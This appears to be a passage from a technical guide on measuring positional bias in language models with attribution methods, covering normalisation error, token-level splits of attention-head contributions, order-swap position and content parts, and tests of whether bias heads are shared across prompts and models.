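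They repeated the test on a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm's variable scale. They had made this version by replacing the scale with a constant in one normalisation at a time, while training the model further so that it could adjust. The error fell to 0%, which follows from the formula because a constant scale makes the error term vanish. A control model with the same amount of extra training but intact normalisation had an error of 57.85%, so the extra training did not cause the drop. The result confirms that the whole discrepancy came from normalisation.

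An error of about half is large, but it may not carry over to positional bias. Baroni and colleagues used the logits of single tokens, not the difference between the logits of two answers. They also tested only GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and uses LayerNorm, while most current open models are far larger and use RMSNorm.

Using single logits rather than logit differences could matter a great deal. Suppose a head has a share of 0.5, and deleting it makes everything else in the stream count for 2% more. If the correct token's logit is 15, the remaining 14.5 grows to 14.79, so the direct effect is 0.21, less than half the share. If we instead split a logit difference of 1.0, the remaining 0.5 grows to 0.51, and the direct effect is 0.49. I therefore expect a smaller error for close choices between two answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

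Some evidence from larger models is consistent with this. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from true-or-false questions and split the resulting change in the logit difference into a direct part and a part due to the new normalization scale. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which use RMSNorm, the scale part was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct part. The two parts had opposite signs in about half of the cases. But deleting a sentence changes many components at once, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error for a single head.

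In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed the activity of one or two neurons that carry much of a true-or-false verdict in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured how the effects of later components changed in response. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change they audited. Rushing and Nanda had estimated that it possibly explained 30% of such compensation, but they replaced the outputs of whole heads. A single neuron usually makes up much less of the residual stream than a head does, so changing it should disturb the normalisation scale less.

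This may also help explain why an earlier study found little cause for concern. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. To see which years a component favoured, they multiplied its output by the unembedding. They called this the logit lens, but it is direct logit attribution without dividing by the scale.

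They then checked the results for the most important neurons in layer 10's MLP. They replaced what each neuron sent directly to the output with what it sent when the starting year ended in 01, without changing the input to later layers, and recorded how the logits changed. Each neuron raised and lowered the logits of the same years as before, but by different amounts. The same was true of the top ten neurons combined.

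The difference in magnitude is unsurprising, since the first method left out the scale and the second compared each neuron's output with its output on another prompt. The agreement in pattern is more useful, but Hanna and colleagues judged it by comparing heatmaps, which can look similar even when individual values differ a lot. Their result supports using shares to see which answers a component favours, but it is weaker support for saying that one head contributes 1.5 times as much as another. The error that Baroni and colleagues measured would matter most for that kind of numerical comparison.

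Computing the exact direct effect takes little compute, because the first step already stored r and every c. A researcher can subtract each c from r, recompute the scale and apply the formula without running the model again. The direct effects can't replace the shares, because they don't generally add up to the logit difference. But if a head's share and its direct effect differ widely, its rank among the components is unreliable.

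## Splitting the preference by token position

Head A adds 2.0 logits to the first-listed stock's lead in both orders, but this figure doesn't show which prompt tokens the head used. To find out, researchers use two different calculations, both called attribution to token positions. The first splits each head's output at the final token position among the tokens the head attended to, and these amounts add up to the head's contribution. The second applies the unembedding to the residual stream at every token position, and most of the resulting values are not contributions to the answer.

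### Splitting a head's share among the tokens it attended to

The information that a head collects from a token is a *value vector*. Once the attention weights are known, the head's output is linear in these vectors, so we can calculate each token's part separately. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the contribution of a source token t to the logit of an answer token y as

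contribution of t = a_t × (u_y · W_O v_t)

Here a_t is the attention weight from the final token position to t, v_t is the value vector at t, W_O is the head's output matrix and u_y is the unembedding direction of y. They then add up the contributions within each of two spans of tokens: a developer's instruction, such as to answer in English, and a user's instruction that conflicts with it.

Their formula scores a single token and ignores the final normalisation. For positional bias, we can replace u_y with d, the direction for the first-listed option minus the second, and divide by the scale:

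contribution of t = a_t × (d · W_O v_t) / s(r)

Everything after the attention weight can be called the token's *value reading*, the amount the head would add to the logit difference if it put all its attention on that token.

Suppose X is listed first and head A puts 0.7 of its attention on the first option, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the rest of the prompt. For simplicity, each of these three parts counts as one token. Their value readings are +3, −3 and +5. Multiplying each reading by its attention gives contributions of 2.1, −0.6 and 0.5, which add up to head A's share of 2.0.

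A head that copied the names it attended to would have readings of +3 and −3. Wang and colleagues found heads like this in GPT-2 small. The more attention these heads paid to a name, the more they wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. But two other heads wrote in the opposite direction to the names they attended to, so attention weights alone can't show which option a head favours. They also can't show by how much, because the rest of the prompt gets a tenth of head A's attention but supplies a quarter of its share.

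The MLP's −0.5 can't be split in this way, because an MLP doesn't draw on other token positions.

Two spans can contribute with opposite signs, as the two stocks do here. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) adds up the contributions of two conflicting instructions over all the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. In 25.6% of conflicts between a system message and a user message, one instruction raised the logit of the model's next token and the other lowered it. The paper reports each instruction's contribution as a fraction of the two combined, and these fractions are hard to interpret when the signs differ. For head A's two options, they would be 140% and −40%.

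There is some evidence that these contributions identify heads that matter. Zeng and Lee's team selected the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's, and in those heads multiplied the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. On one set of prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and editing only the unselected heads gave 5.4%. These results don't test whether the exact sizes of the contributions are right.

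### What the weights do under an order swap

Asking the question with X first and then with Y first shows what a head's attention follows. The table gives head A's contributions with X first and two possible sets of contributions with Y first.

| | X first | Y first, if the head follows the slot | Y first, if the head follows the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
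| Second option | 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 | 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 | 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1 |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |
| Share | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

If the head follows the slot, whichever stock comes first gets 0.7 of the attention, but if it follows the company, X still gets 0.7 when it moves to the second slot. Head A's share is +2.0 in both orders, so its attention follows the slot. Head B's share goes from +1.5 to −1.5, so its attention may well follow the company.

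Swapping the stocks reverses d, so if the tokens in the rest of the prompt supplied the same vector in both orders, their reading would go from +5 to −5. That happens in the right-hand column, where they favour X in either order. For the reading to stay at +5, the vector has to change with the order, so the residual stream at words like "which is better" must already contain information about which stock came first.

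A contribution can change between two runs because its weight or its reading changed. *DeltaTrace* (2026) separates these effects by multiplying the change in weight by the average reading, and the change in reading by the average weight. In the right-hand column, the share is 4.0 lower than with X first. The changed weights on the two stocks account for 3.0 of this drop, and the changed reading on the rest of the prompt accounts for the other 1.0.

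A head can also use slots to find a name without being biased towards either slot. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, earlier heads steer the attention of the heads that copy the name. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the main part of their signal steers attention away from the first or second name, depending on which one is repeated, and another part concerns the name's identity. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a regression of the logit difference on the two signals, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity.

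A model might compare stocks in a similar way, by working out which is better and then attending to that stock's slot. If the stocks were swapped, it would attend to the other slot, so the attention weights would follow the company. Seeing a head attend to the first slot in one order therefore doesn't establish positional bias.

### A source token is not an origin

The source token is where the head reads information, but earlier heads may have added that information to the residual stream there from other tokens. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second "John". Later heads attend to the second "John" and carry this information to the end of the prompt. Splitting the later heads' output by source token would trace it only to the second "John".

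Because of the causal mask, this mixing only runs forwards. The second stock's tokens can contain information about the first, and tokens after both stocks can contain information about either.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) corrects for this mixing with ALTI-Logit. For each layer, the method estimates how much of the residual stream at one token position came from each of the others, and multiplies these estimates across layers. Suppose the stream at the rest of the prompt is 40% its own, 40% from the first option and 20% from the second, and the options' streams are unmixed. ALTI-Logit then splits head A's 0.5 from the rest of the prompt into 0.2 for the rest of the prompt, 0.2 for the first option and 0.1 for the second.

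A drawback is that the same percentages apply to everything in the stream. The record of which stock came first might be a tiny part of the vector but the only part that head A uses. *DePass* (2025) keeps more detail by splitting the residual stream at each token position into one vector for every token in the prompt and carrying these vectors separately through all the layers.

The contribution formula also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why head A puts 0.7 of its attention on the first option. If head A follows the slot, that is what most needs explaining. The head computes this weight by comparing the residual streams at the final token position and at the source, and earlier components wrote to both. In the Mary and John task, the heads that affect where later heads attend have little direct effect on the logits, so their shares would be small even though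 the answer depends on them.

A token's contribution also differs from the effect of blocking attention to it, because the remaining weights must still sum to one. Without the −0.6 from the second option, head A's share would be 2.6. Blocking attention to that option would instead raise the share to 3.25, because the other weights would scale up to 0.875 and 0.125. Rescaling a value vector avoids this problem, which is one reason Zeng and colleagues edited values instead of weights. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, however, groups of heads share value vectors, so one edit affects several heads.

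### Reading the residual stream at every token position

The second calculation applies the logit lens at every token position after each layer and subtracts one option's logit from the other's. *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) calls this direct logit attribution. For a 60-token prompt and a 48-layer model, it gives a grid of 2,880 logit differences.

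Readings before the final token position don't contribute directly to the answer, because the residual stream at those positions affects the answer only through attention heads. Each head applies its own value and output matrices, which may preserve, reverse or discard what the unembedding measures at an earlier position. A token can therefore influence the answer strongly even if its reading is zero, or not at all even if its reading is large.

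Applying the unembedding at an earlier token gives a prediction of the next word at that position. If a prompt begins "Between X and", where X is a stock, the model should predict a name other than X after "and", because people rarely compare a stock with itself. The logit of X will therefore tend to be low there, even though the second stock, Y, hasn't appeared yet and the model can't have compared the two.

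Swapping the order doesn't fix this. After "Between Y and", the logit of Y will tend to be low instead. The first-listed stock's logit minus the second's is then negative in both orders, so a model with no positional bias could look biased towards the second slot.

Such readings can also change sharply from layer to layer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes how GPT-2 Small processes "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again, and a late attention head suppresses that prediction. Suppressing repeated words explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen et al., 2025) found that heads of this kind in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B suppress repeated words even when those words are correct. After "Between X and", a similar head could cause a large change in the late layers that is unrelated to choosing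 a stock.

Later in the prompt, the readings compare two words that are both very unlikely to come next. After "based on", for instance, a model predicts a criterion such as "growth" rather than the name of either stock.

A small reading doesn't show that the model is still undecided either. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compared the logit lens with interventions in models that judge text. The decision appeared in the lens 91% of the way through the network, but interventions placed it at 58%. So the residual stream can contain a decision well before the logit lens detects it.

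### Aligning prompts by role

To average contributions over many prompts, we need to match their tokens. Matching by index often fails because a longer company name shifts every later token. If one template puts the criterion before the stocks and another puts it after, the same index can refer to a stock in one prompt and to the criterion in the other.

It works better to label tokens by role, such as first option, second option, criterion and instruction, and sum the contributions within each role before averaging. If the answers are letters, each option's letter should have a separate role from its description, since one head might copy the letter while another uses the description. The first token of the prompt and the markers that separate chat messages also need their own roles, because they often attract a lot of attention regardless of the text.

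Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, call such a set of labels a schema. In one of their examples, "war" and "Black Plague" have the same role despite their different lengths. Their method traces connections between token positions throughout the model, so the roles must come in the same order in every prompt. "First option" and "second option" keep their order when the stocks are swapped, but "stock X" and "stock Y" don't. Source-token contributions don't require a fixed order, because they all end at the final token position, so we can compare templates that put the criterion in different places.

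Summing contributions over a broad role can hide ones that cancel each other. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections in GPT-2 small by importance on the Mary and John task, once allowing scores at different token positions to cancel and once not. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the same method was used on different samples of prompts.

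The exact boundaries of a role often matter less. When Zeng and Lee's team used whole messages as spans instead of only the conflicting instructions, the edits to Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well in three of four settings. In the fourth, the model followed the system instruction 49.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the narrower spans. It's therefore worth checking whether a result holds when the boundaries change.

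### Layer conductance

*Conductance* is another way to divide a model's output among token positions. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced it to measure the importance of units inside a network. The method starts from a baseline input, for example one in which all the embeddings are zero, and changes it to the real input in small steps. The score for a token position in one layer is

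conductance = sum over steps and vector entries of (change in the entry × sensitivity of the output to that entry)

Because the sensitivity is a gradient through every path in the later layers, conductance includes what a token position contributes through later attention. Neither a lens reading nor a split of one head's output can measure this contribution.

The scores in any layer add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline, so the results depend on the choice of baseline. For example, if the logit difference is 3.0 for the prompt and 0.4 for the baseline, the scores in every layer add up to 2.6. The calculation also needs many gradients, whereas direct logit attribution needs a single run.

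Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window through eight ordinary texts, one word at a time, so that the same words appeared in all ten positions. They then measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next token.

In the early layers, the last two words received about 30% to 40% of the total, where an even spread would give them 20%. Their share rose with depth until almost all of the total was on the last word. The first two words received more than 25% in the early layers of Llama 3 8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, but their share fell in later layers.

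The architecture guarantees part of this rise. After the final layer, only the last token position can affect the prediction, so it must receive all of the conductance, whatever the last word is. How early the rise happens is more informative.

Rahimi and colleagues also found that the profiles hardly changed between texts, even when they scrambled the words (correlations were above 0.99). These correlations are weaker evidence of stability in late layers than in early ones, because two profiles with a tall peak at the last word will correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere.

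The texts contained no options to choose between, so the experiment measured the effect of token position, not slot. The recency it found is a preference for words close to the prediction. In a prompt that ends with "I choose Option", those words belong to neither option, so a model could rely heavily on its last few tokens and still favour the first slot. To study positional bias, researchers could use the logit difference as the output, add up the conductance by role and compare the two option orders.

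Attribution methods can also be biased toward certain positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested several methods on artificial datasets and found that they differed in which parts of a sentence they tended to rank highest. If only one method ranks the first option as most important, that result may be due more to the method than to the model.

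## Telling components that favour a slot from components that favour an answer

Head B supports X in either slot. It adds 1.5 logits to the first-listed stock's lead when X comes first, which is half of the total, and subtracts 1.5 when Y comes first. Both orders are needed to see this, because with X first alone, head B looks like a source of primacy.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes the same problem for accuracy, in a test of whether models can answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone. A model that always picks one slot will do well whenever the right answer is there. To rule this out, the test put the right answer in each of the four slots in turn. If the choice didn't depend on what the options said, the four accuracies would add up to 1. They added up to 1.427, so the content of the options mattered too.

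### The order-swap split for one component

The components' shares add up to the logit difference in each order, so the split into a position part and a content part works for every component separately. If f₁ is a component's share with X first and f₂ its share with Y first, both counted towards the first-listed stock, then

position part: p = (f₁ + f₂) / 2

content part: c = (f₁ − f₂) / 2

| | X first | Y first | Position part | Content part |
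|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MLP | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Head A supplies the whole position part. If we ranked components by the size of their contribution on the X-first prompt alone, head B would come second among the supposed bias heads. Removing its contribution from the sum would leave the position part at 2.0 and change the content part from 1.0 to −0.5, so the model would be just as biased and would now slightly prefer the other stock.

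The split works because swapping the stocks reverses d, the direction for the first-listed stock minus the second. A component that writes the same vector in both orders gets opposite shares, so its position part is zero. Head A has a position part only because it writes a different vector when the order changes.

When the answers are letters and the list always runs A then B, d stays the same, so a component that merely prefers the letter A also gets a position part. Swapping the labels separately, as is done for the whole model, distinguishes this preference from a preference for the first slot.

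Both kinds of preference can exist in one model. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, studied how Llama-2 7B answers multiple-choice questions. They traced the model's general preference for the letter A to directions stored in its MLPs. They also found an attention head that favoured the first option whichever answer was right, even after they reordered the options. Because the first option is usually labelled A, the two preferences normally reinforce each other.

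The normalisation scale can also distort the split, because it may differ between the two runs. Head B's product with d is 3 with X first and −3 with Y first. If the scale were 2 in the first run and 1.5 in the second, its shares would be +1.5 and −2.0. Head B would then have a position part of −0.25, even though it writes the same vector in both runs. Dividing both products by the average of the two scales removes this error, but the shares then no longer add up exactly to the logit difference in each order.

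### Averaging over many pairs

Dimino and colleagues used 18 companies, which make 153 pairs, or 306 ordered pairs. If we average a component's signed shares over all 306, each content part appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the content parts cancel. This leaves the component's average position part, which would be zero for head B.

This requires both orders of every pair. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated answer options through every slot and dropped any question with an incomplete set of rotations, because an incomplete set can create a slot effect by itself. If the Y-first run of our example were missing, the average would include head B's +1.5 but not its −1.5.

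Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation. Head B then scores 1.5, as it did on the X-first prompt, and comes second again.

A threshold applied prompt by prompt has a similar effect. If we keep only shares above 1.0, head A passes in both orders, but head B passes only when X comes first. Over many pairs, a head with strong content parts would pass on about half of the prompts, those where the stock it supports is in the first slot. All of its surviving shares would be positive, so it would look like a head that often causes primacy. Dimino and colleagues keep the layers, token positions and heads whose attributions are above the 90th percentile. A cutoff like this is safe only if it is applied after averaging over both orders.

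Once each pair has been split, averaging the absolute value of the position part reveals heads that favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

Zhou and colleagues instead counted a component as biased only if its push towards the answer labels hardly varied across examples with different right answers. Head B would fail this test because its share swings between +1.5 and −1.5. A head that always favours the first slot might also fail if it does so much more strongly on some pairs than on others, but the order-swap split would still find it.

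### Heads that carry the answer

Large models have heads that resemble head B. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, answers MMLU questions with options labelled A to D. For each component, they took its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit, subtracted its mean contribution across the four letters, and averaged the result over 128 prompts. Just 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

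Measuring contributions towards the correct answer keeps the effects of content and cancels constant preferences, the opposite of measuring them towards the first slot. Suppose a head always raises A's logit by 4. After subtracting the mean across the four letters, it adds 3 to A and −1 to each of the others. If each letter is correct equally often, the head's average contribution to the correct letter is zero.

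Several of the 32 were "correct letter" heads, which at the final token position attend to the letter of the correct option and raise its logit. One of them had the largest direct contribution of any component. On a question whose answer is A, such a head would seem to have a strong primacy bias, but it would push towards D if the answer were D.

These heads seem to find the letter partly by its place in the list. Lieberum and colleagues restricted the heads' comparisons to a few dimensions that roughly represent "nth item in a list". The simplified heads worked as well as the originals with the usual letters, but recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance when the labels were random capital letters. So a head can select a slot by position and still convey which answer is right, as long as it selects the slot that holds the right answer.

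Other heads in Chinchilla attended mostly to one letter, whatever the answer was. They are more like head A, but the labels always ran from A to D, so these heads could be following either the letter or the slot.

The correct letter heads depend on earlier heads that collect information from the text of the correct option, rather than working out the answer themselves. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar division of labour in GPT-2 Medium on a task where it had to name the colour of one of three objects. Late heads copied the colour they attended to most. When the researchers stopped the final token position from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

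A copying head can have a position part even when the bias started in earlier heads. If those heads favour the first slot, the copying head will copy the first option more often.

### A fixed push or an amplified decision

A component can have a position part without favouring either slot. Suppose our example also included a late MLP that adds half of whatever lead it receives. For stocks X and Y, it would receive leads of 3.0 and 1.0 and add 1.5 and 0.5, so its position part would be 1.0. Without head A, it would receive 1.0 and −1.0, and its position part would be zero.

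In their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues test whether a component's push is fixed or depends on the model's answer. They group cases by the sign the model wrote and average each layer's contribution within each group. A layer that pushes towards minus in both groups is a "stamp", and one that supports whichever sign the model wrote is an "amplifier".

On determinant problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved correctly, the MLP in layer 79 acted as an amplifier, adding 3.38 logits towards plus when the model wrote a plus and 2.76 towards minus when it wrote a minus. The MLP in layer 75 of Qwen2.5-72B is a stamp, because it favours a minus whichever sign the model writes. A layer's role can depend on whether the model answers correctly. In Gemma 3 27B, layer 58 acted as a stamp on determinant errors and as an amplifier on correct answers.

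To adapt the test to slots, we group the prompts by whether the model picked the first or the second option, and average each component's share towards the first option within each group. We can't use stocks X and Y alone for this, because the model picks the first slot in both orders. Suppose that for another pair, head B's content part is 3.0 and everything else is unchanged. The logit difference is then 4.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, so the model picks each slot once. Head A gives the first option a fixed push of 2.0 in both orders. Head B adds 3.0 and then −3.0, so it supports the chosen option both times, as does the imaginary MLP, which adds 2.25 and then −0.25.

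Grouping by choice therefore can't distinguish head B from an amplifier, and we need the position part as well:

| | Position part | Average share when the model picks the first slot | Average share when it picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push towards the first slot | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Amplifies an earlier lead | Same direction as the bias in that lead | Positive | Negative |
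| Supports the preferred stock | Zero | Positive | Negative |

The test is also biased towards finding amplifiers. The model's choice depends on the sum of all the shares, so a component whose share varies from prompt to prompt will tend to have pushed towards the winning option, even if it doesn't respond to any earlier decision. Pushing against the choice is therefore good evidence that a component has a fixed push, but supporting the choice in both groups is weaker evidence that it amplifies.

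### When the model almost never picks the second slot

If a model favours the first slot, only the prompts where it picks the second slot can distinguish fixed pushes from amplifiers, because the two look alike on the others. A strongly biased model may pick the second slot on very few prompts. Agarwal and colleagues could not compute the test for Qwen2.5-72B on calculus problems because the model never wrote a plus in 111 solutions. They treated groups of fewer than 15 cases as only suggestive.

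The shortage can be less severe than it looks, because a model that prefers the same summary in both orders picks each slot once. Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favours the second slot, picked the first slot in both orders on only one of the pairs in Zhang and colleagues' test, but that count leaves out the pairs on which it picked each slot once.

So the best remedy is to add pairs in which one option is clearly better. Even a model with a strong primacy bias should pick the better option when it is in the second slot. Using only pairs where the model picks the same option in both orders also helps, because each pair then appears once in each group. If we count c towards the option the model prefers, a component's share on such a pair is p + c when the model picks the first slot and p − c when it picks the second. The component pushes towards the first slot both times only if p is larger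 than |c|.

Components may behave differently on easy pairs than on close ones, however, so it's worth reporting the two kinds separately.

It also helps to decide in advance how many cases are enough to support a conclusion. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether an order swap would change its verdict. They decided beforehand not to report how well the classifiers separated the two outcomes if fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the verdicts changed. A similar rule for slot choices would prevent strong conclusions from a handful of prompts.

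If there are still too few second-slot choices, we can instead use the size of the lead just before a component's layer, measured with the logit lens. Among prompts where the model picks the first slot, an amplifier's share should grow with this lead, while a fixed push should stay about the same. This test is weaker because the lens can miss a decision that the residual stream already contains.

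### Reporting the result

A report should give each component's average share in each order, its position part and an interval around the position part. It should show both orders because a position part of 2.0 could come from shares of +2.0 and +2.0, or from +5.0 and −1.0. In the second case, the component also has a content part of 3.0.

We can compute the interval with a bootstrap. We draw as many pairs as there are in the data, allowing repeats and keeping both orders of a pair together, and average their position parts. We repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* did this for a whole model's bias, with 13 word pairs and 9,999 repetitions. It also reported that 10 to 13 of the pairs showed primacy, depending on the wording.

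Running the same prompt again doesn't add useful data if the model is deterministic. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order for each of four models, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per model.

Pairs that share an option are not independent either. With 18 companies, each one appears in 17 of the 153 pairs, so one unusual company can affect many results. Drawing companies instead of pairs, then using every pair among them, accounts for this. Shaik and colleagues had a similar problem, with 1,802 comparisons from only 79 questions, so they drew whole questions.

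Intervals are harder to interpret when there are thousands of components. If none of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B had a position part, about 256 of their 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance. It's safer to select heads using some of the pairs and estimate their position parts using the others.

To support the claim that a head has no positional bias, researchers can set a range that they consider negligible and check whether the whole interval for the head's bias lies inside it. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* used a range of ±0.15 logits and a 90% interval. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to support the claim, since there may be too few pairs to detect a bias.

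The report should also define its unit of positional bias. Moving X from the second slot to the first raises its lead over Y from −1.0 to 3.0. This change of 4.0 is twice the position part, so one study could report 2.0 and another 4.0 for the same bias.

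## Testing whether components are shared across prompts and model sizes

An attention head that pushes a model toward the first option in prompts about stocks may not do so in prompts about job applicants, and a larger model may have no similar head. Researchers also call components "shared" based on quite different results, some of which could appear even if each prompt category had its own source of bias.

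### What "shared" can mean

Calling components "shared" often means only that the same heads rank high in two prompt categories, as Dimino and colleagues report for Qwen2.5. Heads can rank high in both without doing the same thing. Suppose head A's position part were +2.0 on stocks and −2.0 on job applicants. Ranking by size would put it at the top in both categories, although it favours the first slot for stocks and the second for applicants. Deleting the head might help with both, but subtracting a fixed push towards the first slot would make the bias on applicants worse.

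So the signs should also agree more often than they would by chance. If 80% of the listed heads favour the first slot in each category, two unrelated sets of signs will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

The most useful kind of sharing is transfer, where removing heads chosen on stock prompts also reduces the bias on applicant prompts. Heads with similar ranks and the same sign in both categories may not transfer, because other heads may compensate for their removal in one category but not the other. A head that ranks low on applicant prompts can still transfer if it causes the bias there through later heads.

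### Finding heads on some categories and testing them on others

A head list should have to predict something about prompts that played no part in making it. One way to do this is:

1. Set aside some whole categories, and at least one template, before looking at any attributions.
2. In each remaining category, compute every head's position part, averaged over both orders of every pair.
3. Rank the heads within each category, from the strongest push towards the first slot to the strongest push towards the second, and average the ranks across categories. Averaging the raw values would let the category with the largest bias dominate.
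4. Fix the length of the list, and don't change the list afterwards.
5. In each held-out category, add up the listed heads' position parts and compare the sum with that of the category's own best heads.

Suppose ten listed heads contribute 1.2 logits of the position part in a held-out category. Suppose also that we choose the ten best heads for that category using half of its pairs, and that they contribute 1.6 logits on the other half. The listed heads capture three quarters of the best heads' contribution.

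Pooling all the prompts instead of ranking components separately is risky, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task when everything else is replaced. A circuit scores 1 if it fully matches the model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

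In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on a mix of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so it looked like a shared mechanism. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had mostly combined these two circuits, with 15% of its connections coming only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. Similarly, a list of bias heads found by pooling questions about stocks and applicants could be two separate lists joined together.

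Templates are held out because categories often share their wording. If every prompt says "Which is better in terms of" and only the last word changes, the heads shared across categories may be responding to the sentence pattern. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the Mary and John task. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's were sensitive to smaller changes in wording.

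### What to compare an overlap with

Two lists that each contain a random 10% of a model's heads share 10% of their members on average. Many papers instead report the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads on either list. By that measure, the chance level for the same lists is 5.3%. In general, if each list contains a fraction p of the heads, then

expected share of members = p

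expected Jaccard index ≈ p / (2 − p)

For GPT-2 Small, the top 10% is about 14 of 144 heads, and two unrelated lists would share one or two.

This baseline is usually too low, because heads with large direct contributions tend to be in late layers. If both lists contain only heads from the second half of the network, each is 20% of the heads there. Two unrelated lists would then share 20% of their members, a Jaccard index of 11.1%. A fairer baseline uses random lists with the same number of heads from each layer as the real ones.

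The overlap between categories also has a ceiling, because even two samples of prompts from the same category won't give exactly the same list of heads. To estimate the ceiling, we can split a category into random halves many times, rank the heads in each half and measure the overlap between the two lists. The lists we compare across categories should come from samples the same size as these halves, or the ceiling will be too low. If the overlap expected by chance is 10%, the ceiling is 70% and two categories overlap by 60%, their overlap is five sixths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

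Even circuits extracted from the same kind of prompt can overlap surprisingly little, which lowers the ceiling for comparisons between kinds of prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task, in which a sequence of words began to repeat and the model had to continue it. The study used words from four frequency bands and extracted circuits from three fresh samples per band. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had one of 0.366. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. In Pythia-70M, the two figures were 0.795 and 0.763, so an overlap of 0.37 would be far below the ceiling there but close to it in Pythia-1.4B.

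The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits found for different tasks with one attribution method had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, but circuits found for the same task with two methods averaged only 0.23. So the overlap between two lists of components is hard to interpret if the lists come from different methods.

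### Heads that any answer uses

An overlap well above chance may still have little to do with positional bias. If a model uses the same late heads to output every answer, and those heads receive a bias from earlier components, they will have large position parts in every category.

Ranking heads by the size of their content part as well helps to check whether the overlap is specific to position. Suppose the position-part lists for stocks and applicants share 60% of their heads, but the stocks list also shares 55% with the content-part list for applicants. Most of the overlap could then come from heads that contribute to answers in general.

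Merullo and colleagues found a large overlap between the heads GPT-2 Medium uses in the Mary and John task and those it uses to name the colour of an object. Of the 32 heads used in either task, 25 (78%) were used in both. Two sets of the same sizes, picked at random from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

Both tasks require the model to copy a word from several candidates in the prompt. Circuits for tasks that work differently overlapped much less with the circuits for these two. When the model had to continue a year with a larger number, only 4 of the 18 components in the circuit also appeared in the colour circuit, and 3 in the name circuit. For naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 components appeared in both. Every comparison between listed options involves selecting one, so two categories of stock question should share many heads even if the model has no positional bias.

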